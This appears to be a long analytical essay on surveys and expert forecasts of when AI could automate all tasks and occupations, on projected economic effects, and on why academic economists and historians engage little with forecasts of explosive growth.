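In both cases they told respondents to ignore any built-in advantage of being human, such as being accepted as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The table shows the combined answers from this survey and two earlier ones.

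| Machines could do | Even odds, 2016 survey | Even odds, 2022 survey | Even odds, 2023 survey | 10% chance, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2027 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2037 |

The gap between the dates for all tasks and all occupations has been more than sixty years every time, although machines that could do every task should also be able to do nearly every occupation. The instructions explicitly ruled out economic deployment as a requirement, so slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, though readers often assume it does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, wrongly describes the later date as requiring deployment.

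Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering the other question might have allowed for a war or other disaster that stopped automation altogether. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and reports that the combined answers about tasks reach 80% in 2110. People would have to put the chance of such a disaster at nearly 40% to bring that 80% down to 50%. That seems too high, so the missing assumption probably explains only part of the gap.

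A more promising explanation is the set of questions respondents answered just before. They first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and estimate a date for it. Somebody who has just pictured a hospice nurse may well give a later date than somebody who has pictured a very clever machine. It is not obvious which of them is better placed to judge, because complete automation depends on the hardest job, but one vivid example can have too much influence. Asking people about tasks after the same exercise would help test this explanation.

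The answers are also sensitive to smaller changes in how the question is asked. Half the respondents estimated the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated the probability that it would happen by a given year. For machines that could do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

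### What the average hides

Grace and colleagues averaged all respondents' probabilities for each year. This works poorly for occupations because opinion is so divided. Adamczewski found that many respondents gave full automation almost no chance of being feasible by 2100, while many others thought it nearly certain.

Suppose 55% of researchers are certain that machines will be able to do every job by 2060, and the rest are certain that they won't before 2300. The average probability passes 50% by 2060. If only 45% are in the optimistic group, it doesn't pass 50% until 2300 or later, so a change of mind by one researcher in ten would move the date by at least 240 years. Real opinion is less extreme, but this effect helps explain why the date for occupations moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in the next survey. By Adamczewski's figures, the average probability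 for occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

Averaging doesn't explain the gap between the two questions, though. Among people who could choose the year, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations.

Adamczewski prefers to merge the two questions and use the median respondent, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A single set of figures is harder to quote selectively, and he found that people report the result for tasks far more often than the one for occupations. But 2073 is a compromise between answers to two questions, and merging them means assuming that both are about the same event.

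The 2023 answers are also getting old. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace (2025) wrote that a fourth wave took place in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon". By May 2026, the blog of AI Impacts, which runs the survey, had still not listed those results.

### Who answers the question

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, but the team checked whether this had distorted the results and found little sign that it had. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. A more basic limitation is that most respondents, though they know a lot about AI, are not specialists in forecasting it. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than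 people.

People who choose to forecast AI can give very different answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group who answered a question that defined high-level machine intelligence in almost the same way. Half expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Most said they had experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People who already think AI is advancing dangerously fast have more reason to take part in a forecasting exercise like this.

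A newer panel of specialists is more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and policy researchers in April and May to forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It was allowed to cost up to five times as much as a person.

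The median expert gave this version of AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. After allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probability of arrival reaches 50% in about 2057. That is about ten years later than the 2047 date given by Grace and colleagues' respondents, even though this version of AGI doesn't have to do physical work or be cheaper than people.

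The panel was too cautious about at least one near-term question. The research group METR measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI systems fail more than 20% of the time. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress the experts expected over eight months had already happened. This is a reason to think that the panel underestimates the pace, though it doesn't show that 2050 is too late, since AI has advanced fastest in software.

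### What would rapid progress do to the economy?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked how fast AI would progress and how that would affect growth and jobs. They surveyed 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

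Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour to take a survey that lasted eight hours on average, but only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those who didn't, so the researchers gave more weight to the under-represented ones. Only two of the economists who finished came from the researchers' list of well-known economists.

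Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

- **Slow progress:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and does half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
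- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. They then forecast the American economy, first allowing for all three scenarios and then assuming each in turn.

For 2030, every group's median forecast was economic growth of about 2.5% a year, close to the recent rate. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall slightly from 62.6% to between 61% and 62%. Assuming rapid progress raised the growth forecasts to between 3.3% and 3.7%. The groups differed more about 2050:

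| Median forecast for 2050 | Growth, overall | Growth, if progress is rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Population ageing explains some of the fall in participation. The economists expected participation of 59.2% even if AI progressed slowly, so rapid progress accounts for about four percentage points of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs. They also expected the labour share to fall from 55% in 2025 to 45% in 2050 if progress was rapid, while the AI specialists expected 40%.

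These would be large changes, but most have precedents. The American economy grew by about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973, and labor force participation was below 60% in the 1960s, before so many women had paid jobs. No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth of 30%.

Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050, which is surprisingly little if machines surpass people at most tasks. In the task model, cheap, plentiful machines could at least double output by taking over only half of all tasks. The economists must therefore expect employers to adopt the machines very slowly or the remaining tasks to be severe bottlenecks. In their written explanations, they mostly mentioned slow adoption, pointing to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages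 of energy and chips. But in this scenario the machines already exist by 2030, so those obstacles would have to hold back growth for another twenty years.

The forecasts may be modest partly because the survey displayed historical data prominently next to the questions. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to that data.

There is also a lot of uncertainty around the medians. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, which gave about a 10% chance that growth would exceed 8.4% a year and a slightly larger chance that participation would be below 45%.

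### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Growth in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
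|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the effects of AI | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace of AI | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Contrary to Cunningham's claim, disagreement about the effects adds far more to the spread in forecasts than disagreement about the pace. But most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what will happen, rather than from disagreement between economists.

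The economists did disagree about the pace of progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress less than a 7% chance, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect even rapid progress to change growth little. Suppose two economists agree that it would add one percentage point to growth, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their growth forecasts will differ by only 0.2 points. If they both thought it would raise growth to 30%, the same disagreement would separate their forecasts by more than five points. The result therefore describes people who expect moderate effects, and might not hold among people who think explosive growth is possible.

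The calculation for 2050 has another weakness, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two economists who imagine the same AI in 2030 may still expect very different AI by 2045. The method counts this difference as disagreement about economic effects, although it is about the pace of AI progress. Karger and colleagues also concede that respondents may have pictured different things under the same scenario. Those who departed from the description usually assumed that AI would improve faster at mental work than at robotics. The evidence against Cunningham is therefore stronger for 2030 than for 2050.

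### Forecasts from late 2026

More recent forecasts of employment are also modest. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines predictions from users of a public forecasting site. On 5 December 2026, its median forecast was that American employment would be 0.9% lower in 2030 than in 2025, and 2.2% lower in 2035. The range for 2035 was wide, with a 50% chance of a change between an 11% fall and a 4.5% rise. The forecasters expected employment to rise 0.7% by 2035 if AI stopped improving on benchmarks, so they attributed a loss of about three percentage points to further progress.

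Metaculus forecasters expect 10% fewer software developers by 2035 but 12% more registered nurses, about twice the growth in the official projections. They also expect an average working week of 36.5 hours, far more than the fifteen Keynes predicted. Only 61 people had contributed to the 2035 employment forecast, and some were much more pessimistic than the median. One contributor quoted by Metaculus expects mass unemployment by 2035. Another argues that replacement can be slow even when a technology is clearly obsolete, noting that the number of photo processing workers took five years to halve after 2010.

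These forecasts are about adoption, so they are compatible with the early dates that several well-known commentators now give for what machines will be able to do. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a 27 November episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, featured Ege Erdil, co-author of the case for explosive growth, and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in 2027. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI's contribution to its own development will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

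Erdil's view seems to have changed quickly. When Patel interviewed him and Besiroglu in April 2025, the first part was headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", which implies about 2055. If AGI and full automation are roughly the same thing here, Erdil's date moved about 15 years earlier in 19 months. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030.

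Forecasters who share an employer and much of the same data can still disagree. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* records a discussion in which Erdil and a colleague there gave estimates for important milestones that differed by factors of two or three.

| Who | What they expect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | by 2030 |
| Epoch AI's forecasters | Every task | 2030 |
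| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI for non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | 2116 |

The individuals at the top of the table are not a representative sample. They are well known partly because they have striking views about AI, and people with no particular date in mind seldom discuss the question on podcasts. The survey of AI researchers is more representative but three years old.

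Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that nothing companies achieve in the laboratory will suddenly put everybody out of work, but that jobs will change radically. He could be right even if Kokotajlo is right about superintelligence, because employers would still have to reorganise their work around it.

### A measured trend

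The Remote Labor Index is more concrete than these opinions. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

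Progress has been uneven across companies. In Anthropic's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was at about 21%, the same as Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5. According to TheZvi's *AI #175*, an earlier model in the Fable series had already produced a sharp rise by July, which means much of the increase came from one family of models.

In October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5% of a collection of freelance projects, and thirteen months later the best agent completed about 42%. If the ratio of failures to successes kept falling at that pace, the success rate would pass 90% before the end of 2027. Two measurements are a weak basis for a forecast, and the last projects may be much harder than the first. Still, the rise makes the economists' slow-progress scenario look less likely than they thought. In that scenario, AI can do half of day-long freelance software jobs in 2030, but Fable 5.2 could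 already do two-fifths of the freelance projects in 2026.

The index leaves out most of what separates this kind of work from complete automation:

- It covers only work that people can do remotely, so it excludes nursing, building, cleaning and everything else that needs a body.
- A freelance project has a defined result, whereas many employees take responsibility for something over months or years.
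- The score measures quality, not the full cost of using the agent, which includes checking its work.
- It doesn't measure how many clients have actually replaced freelancers with AI.

A score of 100% would therefore support an early date for AGI in non-physical work, but would be compatible with complete automation in either 2047 or 2116. Progress in robotics matters more for choosing between those two dates. Erdil predicts that by 2027, AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

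## Why have academic economists engaged so little, and is that changing?

Academic economists have written thousands of papers about AI, and a growing number of these papers model an economy in which machines can do nearly everything people can. The complaint that economists ignore the whole subject is too broad, and it has become less accurate since 2025. Economists pay far less attention to forecasts that extrapolate growth from the distant past. Journals discourage speculative work. But most economists who have thought about rapid AI progress also expect its effects to be moderate, so they have little reason to study explosive growth.

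### What economists have studied

Grilli, Mariotti and Marzano (2024) described economic research on AI as "relatively limited" when they introduced a special issue meant to encourage more of it. Two years later there was plenty, and a single issue of RePEc's regular bulletin *New Economics Papers on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 26 papers, including one on how people value music made by AI and an experiment on whether people follow rules set by an AI.

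Most economics research on AI concerns AI that already exists. *Mapping the Landscape of the Economics of AI Literature*, which covers more than 4,600 academic papers, found many about supply chains, labour markets and language models. It also found a gap in research on how to measure the growth AI produces, which is close to what long-run forecasters most want to know.

Reports from the American Economic Association's annual meeting, the largest event in the profession, also describe strong interest in AI. Planet Money's *What America's top economists are saying about AI and inequality* (2025) called AI by far the hottest topic at the January 2025 meeting, and Roberts (2026), in *ASSA 2026*, reported that it dominated again a year later. Asia Business Daily's *AI Expected to Boost Annual Labor Productivity by 1.8%* (2026) also reported many more sessions on AI in 2026, but described the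 previous meeting as mainly about tariffs, inflation and monetary policy. None of the three gave the number of sessions, so it's hard to know how fast interest grew.

The forecasts at the 2026 meeting were for gains that would be substantial by normal standards but tiny compared with explosive growth of 30% a year. Anthropic's chief economist estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for a decade. After ten years, an hour of work would produce about 20% more than it otherwise would have. An OECD economist expected AI to add between 0.3 and 0.9 points a year to total factor productivity growth in the United States.

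In September 2025, economists studied much more powerful AI at a conference run by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation whose working papers are widely read in the field. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that they asked participants to "suspend disbelief" and assume that AI as capable as the brightest people in nearly every mental field already existed. In one of the resulting volume's sixteen chapters, the economist Ben Jones examines how much unlimited intelligence would speed up research if experiments and regulatory approval still took time. Other chapters cover how governments could raise taxes once wages had shrunk, and where people would find meaning if machines did most of the work.

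The organisers told contributors what to assume, so the chapters don't show what the contributors expect to happen. Brynjolfsson, one of the organisers, opened the conference by saying that economists needed to "radically increase our attention" to AI.

A few prominent economists had taken the possibility seriously much earlier. At the NBER's first conference on AI in 2017, Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist with a Nobel prize in economics, said he doubted there was much people could do that computers would not eventually do. Agrawal and colleagues describe the conference volume as mostly about AI for narrow tasks, but it also contained Aghion and colleagues' model of what happens when machines take over every task. Nordhaus published his tests for an approaching singularity in 2021.

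Forecasts from millennia of data get much less attention. None of the sixteen chapters, as Agrawal and colleagues describe them, tries to extrapolate the growth of the world economy since prehistory. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "Grand Challenges" for the field, which include growth but not reconstructing ancient output. Economists are willing to use ancient data. Kremer's article on population since prehistory appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, but he mostly used the data to explain the past. Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in modern statistics. Roodman did use ancient data to make a forecast, but he waited six years before posting his paper as a preprint.

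### What 200 signatures show

In July 2026 economists made their most visible statement on the subject so far. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the number was approaching 2,000. The first 200 included computer scientists and, according to KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although some news reports described the group as economists.

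The signers wrote that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. This scenario is far bolder than what economists usually forecast in surveys. But people who gave it a 5% chance and people who gave it a 90% chance could both have signed honestly, and Axios attributes the broad agreement partly to how short and vague the statement was.

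Daron Acemoglu, for example, signed the statement because he wants companies to develop AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that Acemoglu thinks AI is likely to displace 10% of jobs within a decade, which would be painful but far short of complete automation. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution ridiculed the statement, though he accepted that AI might have big effects. He objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and he was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. Judging by these remarks, Acemoglu and Cochrane disagree more about government than about AI.

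Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek organised the earlier conference, edited the volume, wrote the research agenda and, with Tom Cunningham, organised the statement. These are therefore not four separate signs that the profession has changed its mind. But 16 Nobel laureates backed the statement, so the three economists' concern has spread well beyond their own circle.

Some of the economists most interested in the subject no longer work at universities. Cunningham is at the research group METR, and Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic. joelbkr, a former economics researcher who also works at METR, points out in *Economists, mobilize* that many of the most influential people in the economics of AI have left academia or decided against it. If taking AI seriously tends to lead to a job at an AI company or research group, academic economists will look less engaged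 than economists in general.

Many economists who stayed do not expect much disruption. A month before the statement, a *Wall Street Journal* survey asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains.

### Do journals discourage the subject?

Jakub Growiec, a growth theorist in Warsaw, blames journals for economists' limited engagement. In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*, he describes trying to publish a paper he wrote with Klaus Prettner about economic growth and the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Audiences at conferences and seminars received the paper well, but editors rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. One rejection came from *Futures*, a journal about the study of the future,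 whose editors considered the topic outside its scope.

When an editor finally sent the paper out for review, the referees complained that its probabilities of extinction were subjective and had no empirical support. Growiec replies that the probability of superhuman AI wiping out humanity can't be estimated from past cases, because there are none. He adds that the paper's argument doesn't depend on any particular probability, because in most circumstances even a very small one would justify spending more on preventing extinction.

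His broader explanation is that journals prefer empirical studies, which in this field go out of date almost immediately. Economists may only begin to understand the effects of GPT-3 once people are using GPT-5. In a separate online comment, Growiec says that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish.

This is one person's experience, and authors seldom agree with the people who reject their work. If journals rejected 70% of submissions without review, about one paper in twelve would be rejected this way seven times in a row by chance. Editors might also be more uncomfortable with extinction than with automation. One reader replied to Growiec that about ten of the reader's own papers on transformative AI had passed peer review after many rejections. Growiec himself had already published *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*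 (2024) in an economics journal. Wang and Wong's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (2025), which models unemployment caused by AI, has since appeared in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*.

A broader Philadelphia Fed study examined the titles and abstracts of 281,102 economics papers since 1985. It classed papers as "cutting-edge" if they used more new phrases than others from the same year, and as "traditional" if they used older ones. Cutting-edge papers received more than twice as many citations, but among published papers with similar citation counts, they were 50% less likely to have appeared in a top journal. The Philadelphia Fed concludes that editors at top journals are particularly conservative.

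The comparison may exaggerate this conservatism, because papers in top journals get more citations partly as a result of being published there. Suppose a traditional paper and a cutting-edge one each have 100 citations. If new topics attract readers by themselves, the cutting-edge paper could have reached that number in an ordinary journal, while the traditional paper probably needed a famous journal to reach it. Cutting-edge papers would then appear in top journals less often than traditional papers with as many citations, even if editors had no bias against them.

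The same data show that economists can move quickly. Research on the "COVID crisis" peaked two quarters after coverage in the *New York Times* did, though research on the global financial crisis peaked two and a half years after the news did. New methods take an average of 10.4 years to go from half their peak popularity to the peak, compared with 4.6 years for policy topics. Both crises had already happened and produced data that economists could study. Because human-level AI does not yet exist, economists who want to study it have to build a model and defend its assumptions, which is the kind of work Growiec found hard to publish.

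Economists might also stay quiet outside journals because they worry about their careers. joelbkr claims to know tenured professors at top-ten departments who privately agree that AI may soon transform the world, and he tells economists to accept the risk that colleagues will think them cranks. If many economists are waiting for someone else to speak first, a statement signed by famous people should lead more of them to sign. The rapid growth in signatures fits that theory, but publicity alone could have had the same effect, and not all the new signers were economists.

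A related explanation is that economists miss the forecasts because of where they are published. Davidson's and Karnofsky's came from a grant-maker, and others came from blogs and independent research groups. But economists also read work that journals haven't yet published. Three series of working papers account for about 37% of the Philadelphia Fed's sample. A report on a grant-maker's website is easier to overlook than a paper in one of those series, which may help explain why few economists discuss Roodman's model. It can't explain much about task models, which economists developed themselves and circulated in the usual way.

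### Steady growth and false alarms

Critics also say that economists are used to steady growth and therefore find an explosion hard to imagine. The simplest growth models encourage this habit. They represent the economy as

output = A × F(K, L)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The modeller typically has A rise at a fixed rate, say 1% a year, and growth in output per person then settles at a constant rate too. The model can't predict that technology will speed up, because its rate of progress is an assumption.

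The Australian Treasury's *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026) is a lecture in which Andrew Leigh, a minister and former economics professor, questions eight standard assumptions, beginning with this one. Leigh would replace the single number A with a separate productivity level for each task. He also wonders whether good judgment will become the scarce skill that determines wages, as education used to. That could happen while people are better than machines at judging what to do, but under complete automation they would lose that advantage. So even an economist who wants to rebuild the theory may be thinking mainly of AI that still needs people.

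Specialists in growth use more than the simple model. Aghion and colleagues, Nordhaus, and Trammell and Korinek all use models that allow explosive growth, and Jones and Tonetti found that even their "business as usual" case came close to it. The habit of assuming steady growth could still influence the many economists who work on other subjects and last thought about growth theory as students. It is also partly justified, since income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year since about 1870, and anyone who expects that to change soon should have to explain why.

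Economists are more likely to mention past false alarms about job losses. Planet Money cites Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists and reports that jobs for translators also seemed to be growing in early 2025. Brynjolfsson told its reporter that radiologists do about 27 different tasks, and that AI can take over some tasks in nearly any job but "almost never" all of them.

This is a good reason to doubt that a machine will eliminate a job by doing one part of it very well, but a weaker reason to doubt complete automation, in which machines could do all 27 tasks. No whole economy has ever been automated in that way, so economists who rely on the historical record have to argue that some tasks will always remain or that new ones will keep appearing. Brynjolfsson says "almost never", which leaves room for exceptions. Planet Money's reporter, who had just ridden in a driverless taxi,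 thought that people who drive for a living had real reason to worry.

The evidence on jobs has also become more worrying since then. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, describes a project by Brynjolfsson and the payroll company ADP that tracks 4.6 million workers. The project found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was falling by more than 4% a year in occupations exposed to AI, even though the labour market as a whole looked calm.

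Economists disagree about how many jobs count as exposed to AI. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five ways of measuring exposure. Some are based on records of what people do with AI, while others are based on judgments of what AI could do, which give systematically higher figures. The measures differ most for the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Economists who can't agree on which jobs AI affects today might reasonably hesitate to predict what it will do by 2060.

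### Is AI a tool or a worker?

Some AI researchers think that studying economics makes people worse at reasoning about human-level AI. Economics students learn to divide the inputs to production into labour (people) and capital (including machines and buildings). Human-level AI would count as capital because somebody would own it, but it would behave more like labour. It could learn an unfamiliar job, start a company or work out for itself what needed doing. An economist who classes it as capital may picture a better version of today's machines and assume people will still be needed to use them.

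These critics base an argument for explosive growth on two standard lessons in economics. One is that extra workers don't make labour permanently less valuable, because a larger population also finds more things to do. The other is that many products get cheaper as companies gain experience making them. Both would apply to human-level AI. Each batch would make the next one cheaper to produce without making the AI's work less valuable, so companies would keep producing more. Markets normally settle when another unit costs as much as it is worth, but the cost of another unit of AI would stay below its value.

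The usual reply is that a market can balance supply and demand today and still grow enormously over the next ten years. Economists have models of this. A shortage of chips, energy or land could also make the next batch of machines more expensive. The loop these critics describe, in which machines produce the output that pays for more machines, already drives explosive growth in the task models. Trammell and Korinek even compare robots to immigrants, a comparison that would not suit an ordinary tool.

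The criticism is therefore wrong about the specialists, but it may be right about many other economists. At the 2026 annual meeting, for instance, Anthropic's chief economist based his estimate on what current models can do, and acknowledged that it would be too low if AI advanced rapidly. Estimating the effects of current AI is fine, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a forecast about AI in general. Growiec agrees with much of the criticism, and finds it very hard to challenge assumptions that macroeconomists have made for a century.

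Economists who describe AI as a tool may also be saying what they want rather than what they expect. Acemoglu wrote that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect an agenda for "displacing humans from meaningful work." He clearly understands that AI could replace workers, which is why he wants companies to build something else. Brynjolfsson's argument that AI should complement people instead of imitating them is also a recommendation, not a prediction that imitation will fail.

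Most models also rest on assumptions that are harder to notice, such as that only people consume things, that people know what they want, and that the law will protect their property even from machines far more capable than they are. If those assumptions failed, a fast-growing economy might benefit people little. But growth could be just as fast, so these objections are mostly about who would gain from explosive growth, not whether it would happen.

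### What economists say when somebody asks them

Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, accuses mainstream economists of "tunnel vision". But economists may have considered the argument for explosive growth and rejected it. The survey by Karger and colleagues helps to test this, because they asked economists directly about very capable AI.

On average, the economists gave moderate or rapid progress by 2030 a combined chance of 61%, yet their median forecast for growth in 2050 was only 3.5% a year even if progress was rapid. Publishing incentives can't explain such a low growth forecast, since no editor had to approve it. The obscurity of long-run automation forecasts can't explain it either, because the survey described what AI would be able to do. Thinking of AI as a tool is a less likely explanation here than usual, since machines surpass people at most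 mental and physical tasks in the rapid scenario, though some respondents may have pictured something weaker.

The answers fit better with an attachment to steady growth, especially since the survey showed past growth rates next to the questions. They also fit with genuine disagreement, because the economists gave substantive reasons for their forecasts, such as slow adoption and shortages of energy and chips. The survey can't separate the two explanations, since someone used to steady growth will also find arguments about bottlenecks convincing.

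Economists disagree among themselves over similar questions. The International Center for Law and Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) found that the sharpest disputes about AI and growth concern the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely firms adopt it, and how much they invest in the changes needed to make it useful. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI cuts costs by a fifth on the tasks where firms use it. If it suits 25% of tasks and firms adopt it for 40% of those, total costs fall by 2%. If it suits 80% and firms adopt it for all of them, total costs fall by 16%.

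Even the larger figure is a one-off saving. The calculation doesn't include firms using the extra output to build more machines, or the machines discovering better technology. An economist who only adds up cost savings will therefore get a moderate answer almost regardless of the inputs, while one who includes those feedbacks can get explosive growth. Leaving them out is reasonable in a forecast of the next ten years if machines can't yet do this building and research without people, but it would be a serious omission in a forecast of complete automation.

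Wilkins (2026), in *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, presented Karger and colleagues' survey as a sign that economists were changing their minds. The survey can't show this because economists took it only once. The few who finished such a long survey are also probably more interested in the subject than other economists. Those who declined might have been even more dismissive, or simply busy.

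The survey answers nevertheless suggest why more evidence of fast AI progress might not persuade economists. joelbkr quotes Cunningham's argument that AI has more than a 10% chance of surpassing people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, that this would be an unprecedented shock, and that economists should therefore treat it as urgently as the Second World War or COVID. The economists in the survey gave rapid progress a 14% chance by 2030, so many of them could accept the first claim. They disagree with the second, because the one percentage point they expect rapid progress to add to growth would not be an unprecedented shock. To persuade them, somebody would have to show that employers will adopt AI quickly and that the tasks it can't do won't hold output back.

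## Why do historians mostly stay out of the debate?

Historians write about AI, but few of them say whether or when machines will do all the work. Judging from their published work, this is partly because many think that large changes depend on events that could have gone differently, that figures from very different periods don't belong on one curve, and that prediction isn't a historian's job. When historians do write about automation, they tend to study why people keep expecting it, which doesn't settle whether those people are right.

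### What the claim of silence rests on

Nobody seems to have surveyed historians about long-run forecasts of automation or counted their articles on the subject. The claim that they ignore these forecasts is therefore based on impression, and any account of their reasons is inferred from what some of them have written.

Fisher and Severini (2025), of Georgetown University's department of government, make the complaint most directly. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they accuse academics, especially in the humanities and social sciences, of "indifference" to long-term technological change and "dismissiveness" towards questions that seem to come from the technology industry. They cite two older works in support, but neither measures what historians think of these forecasts. In a 1991 article, published years before Hanson's and Roodman's forecasts, the historian David Christian argued for history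 on a much larger scale. In 2007, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed that most AI researchers were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil.

Historians do discuss AI. The American Historical Association's journal is accepting proposals until 30 December 2026 for essays that place AI within the history of labour, empire, media and other subjects. The editors want historians to "complicate these narratives of novelty". None of the suggested topics is about what machines will eventually be able to do. *Rewriting the Past?*, a panel at the association's annual meeting in January 2026, was about history education. Gilman's *AI Is the Historiographical Wave of the Future* describes a mood among some historians, ranging from weary scepticism to hostility, about the use of language models in research.

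Theorists of history have engaged more with the forecasts. *Historical Futures* (Simon and Tamm, 2021) discusses superintelligence and Hanson's idea of a society of emulated human brains. It calls such futures "disconnective" because they would break with the past instead of continuing its progress or decline. *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021), in the same series, traces how mainly American writers since the 1960s have imagined a posthuman future. Both articles interpret the forecasts as ideas but don't test them. But if Simon and Tamm are right that such futures would break with the past, extrapolating from the past is a poor way to predict them. That would give historians a reason to stay out of the debate, but it would equally be an objection to Roodman's method.

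### A historian who did make a forecast

Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist of ancient Greece at Stanford, is the best-known exception. In *Why the West Rules—for Now* (2010), he scored Eastern and Western societies over 15,000 years on their ability to get things done. According to Parry's *The Shape of History* (2013), Morris presented the results at CIA headquarters in 2011.

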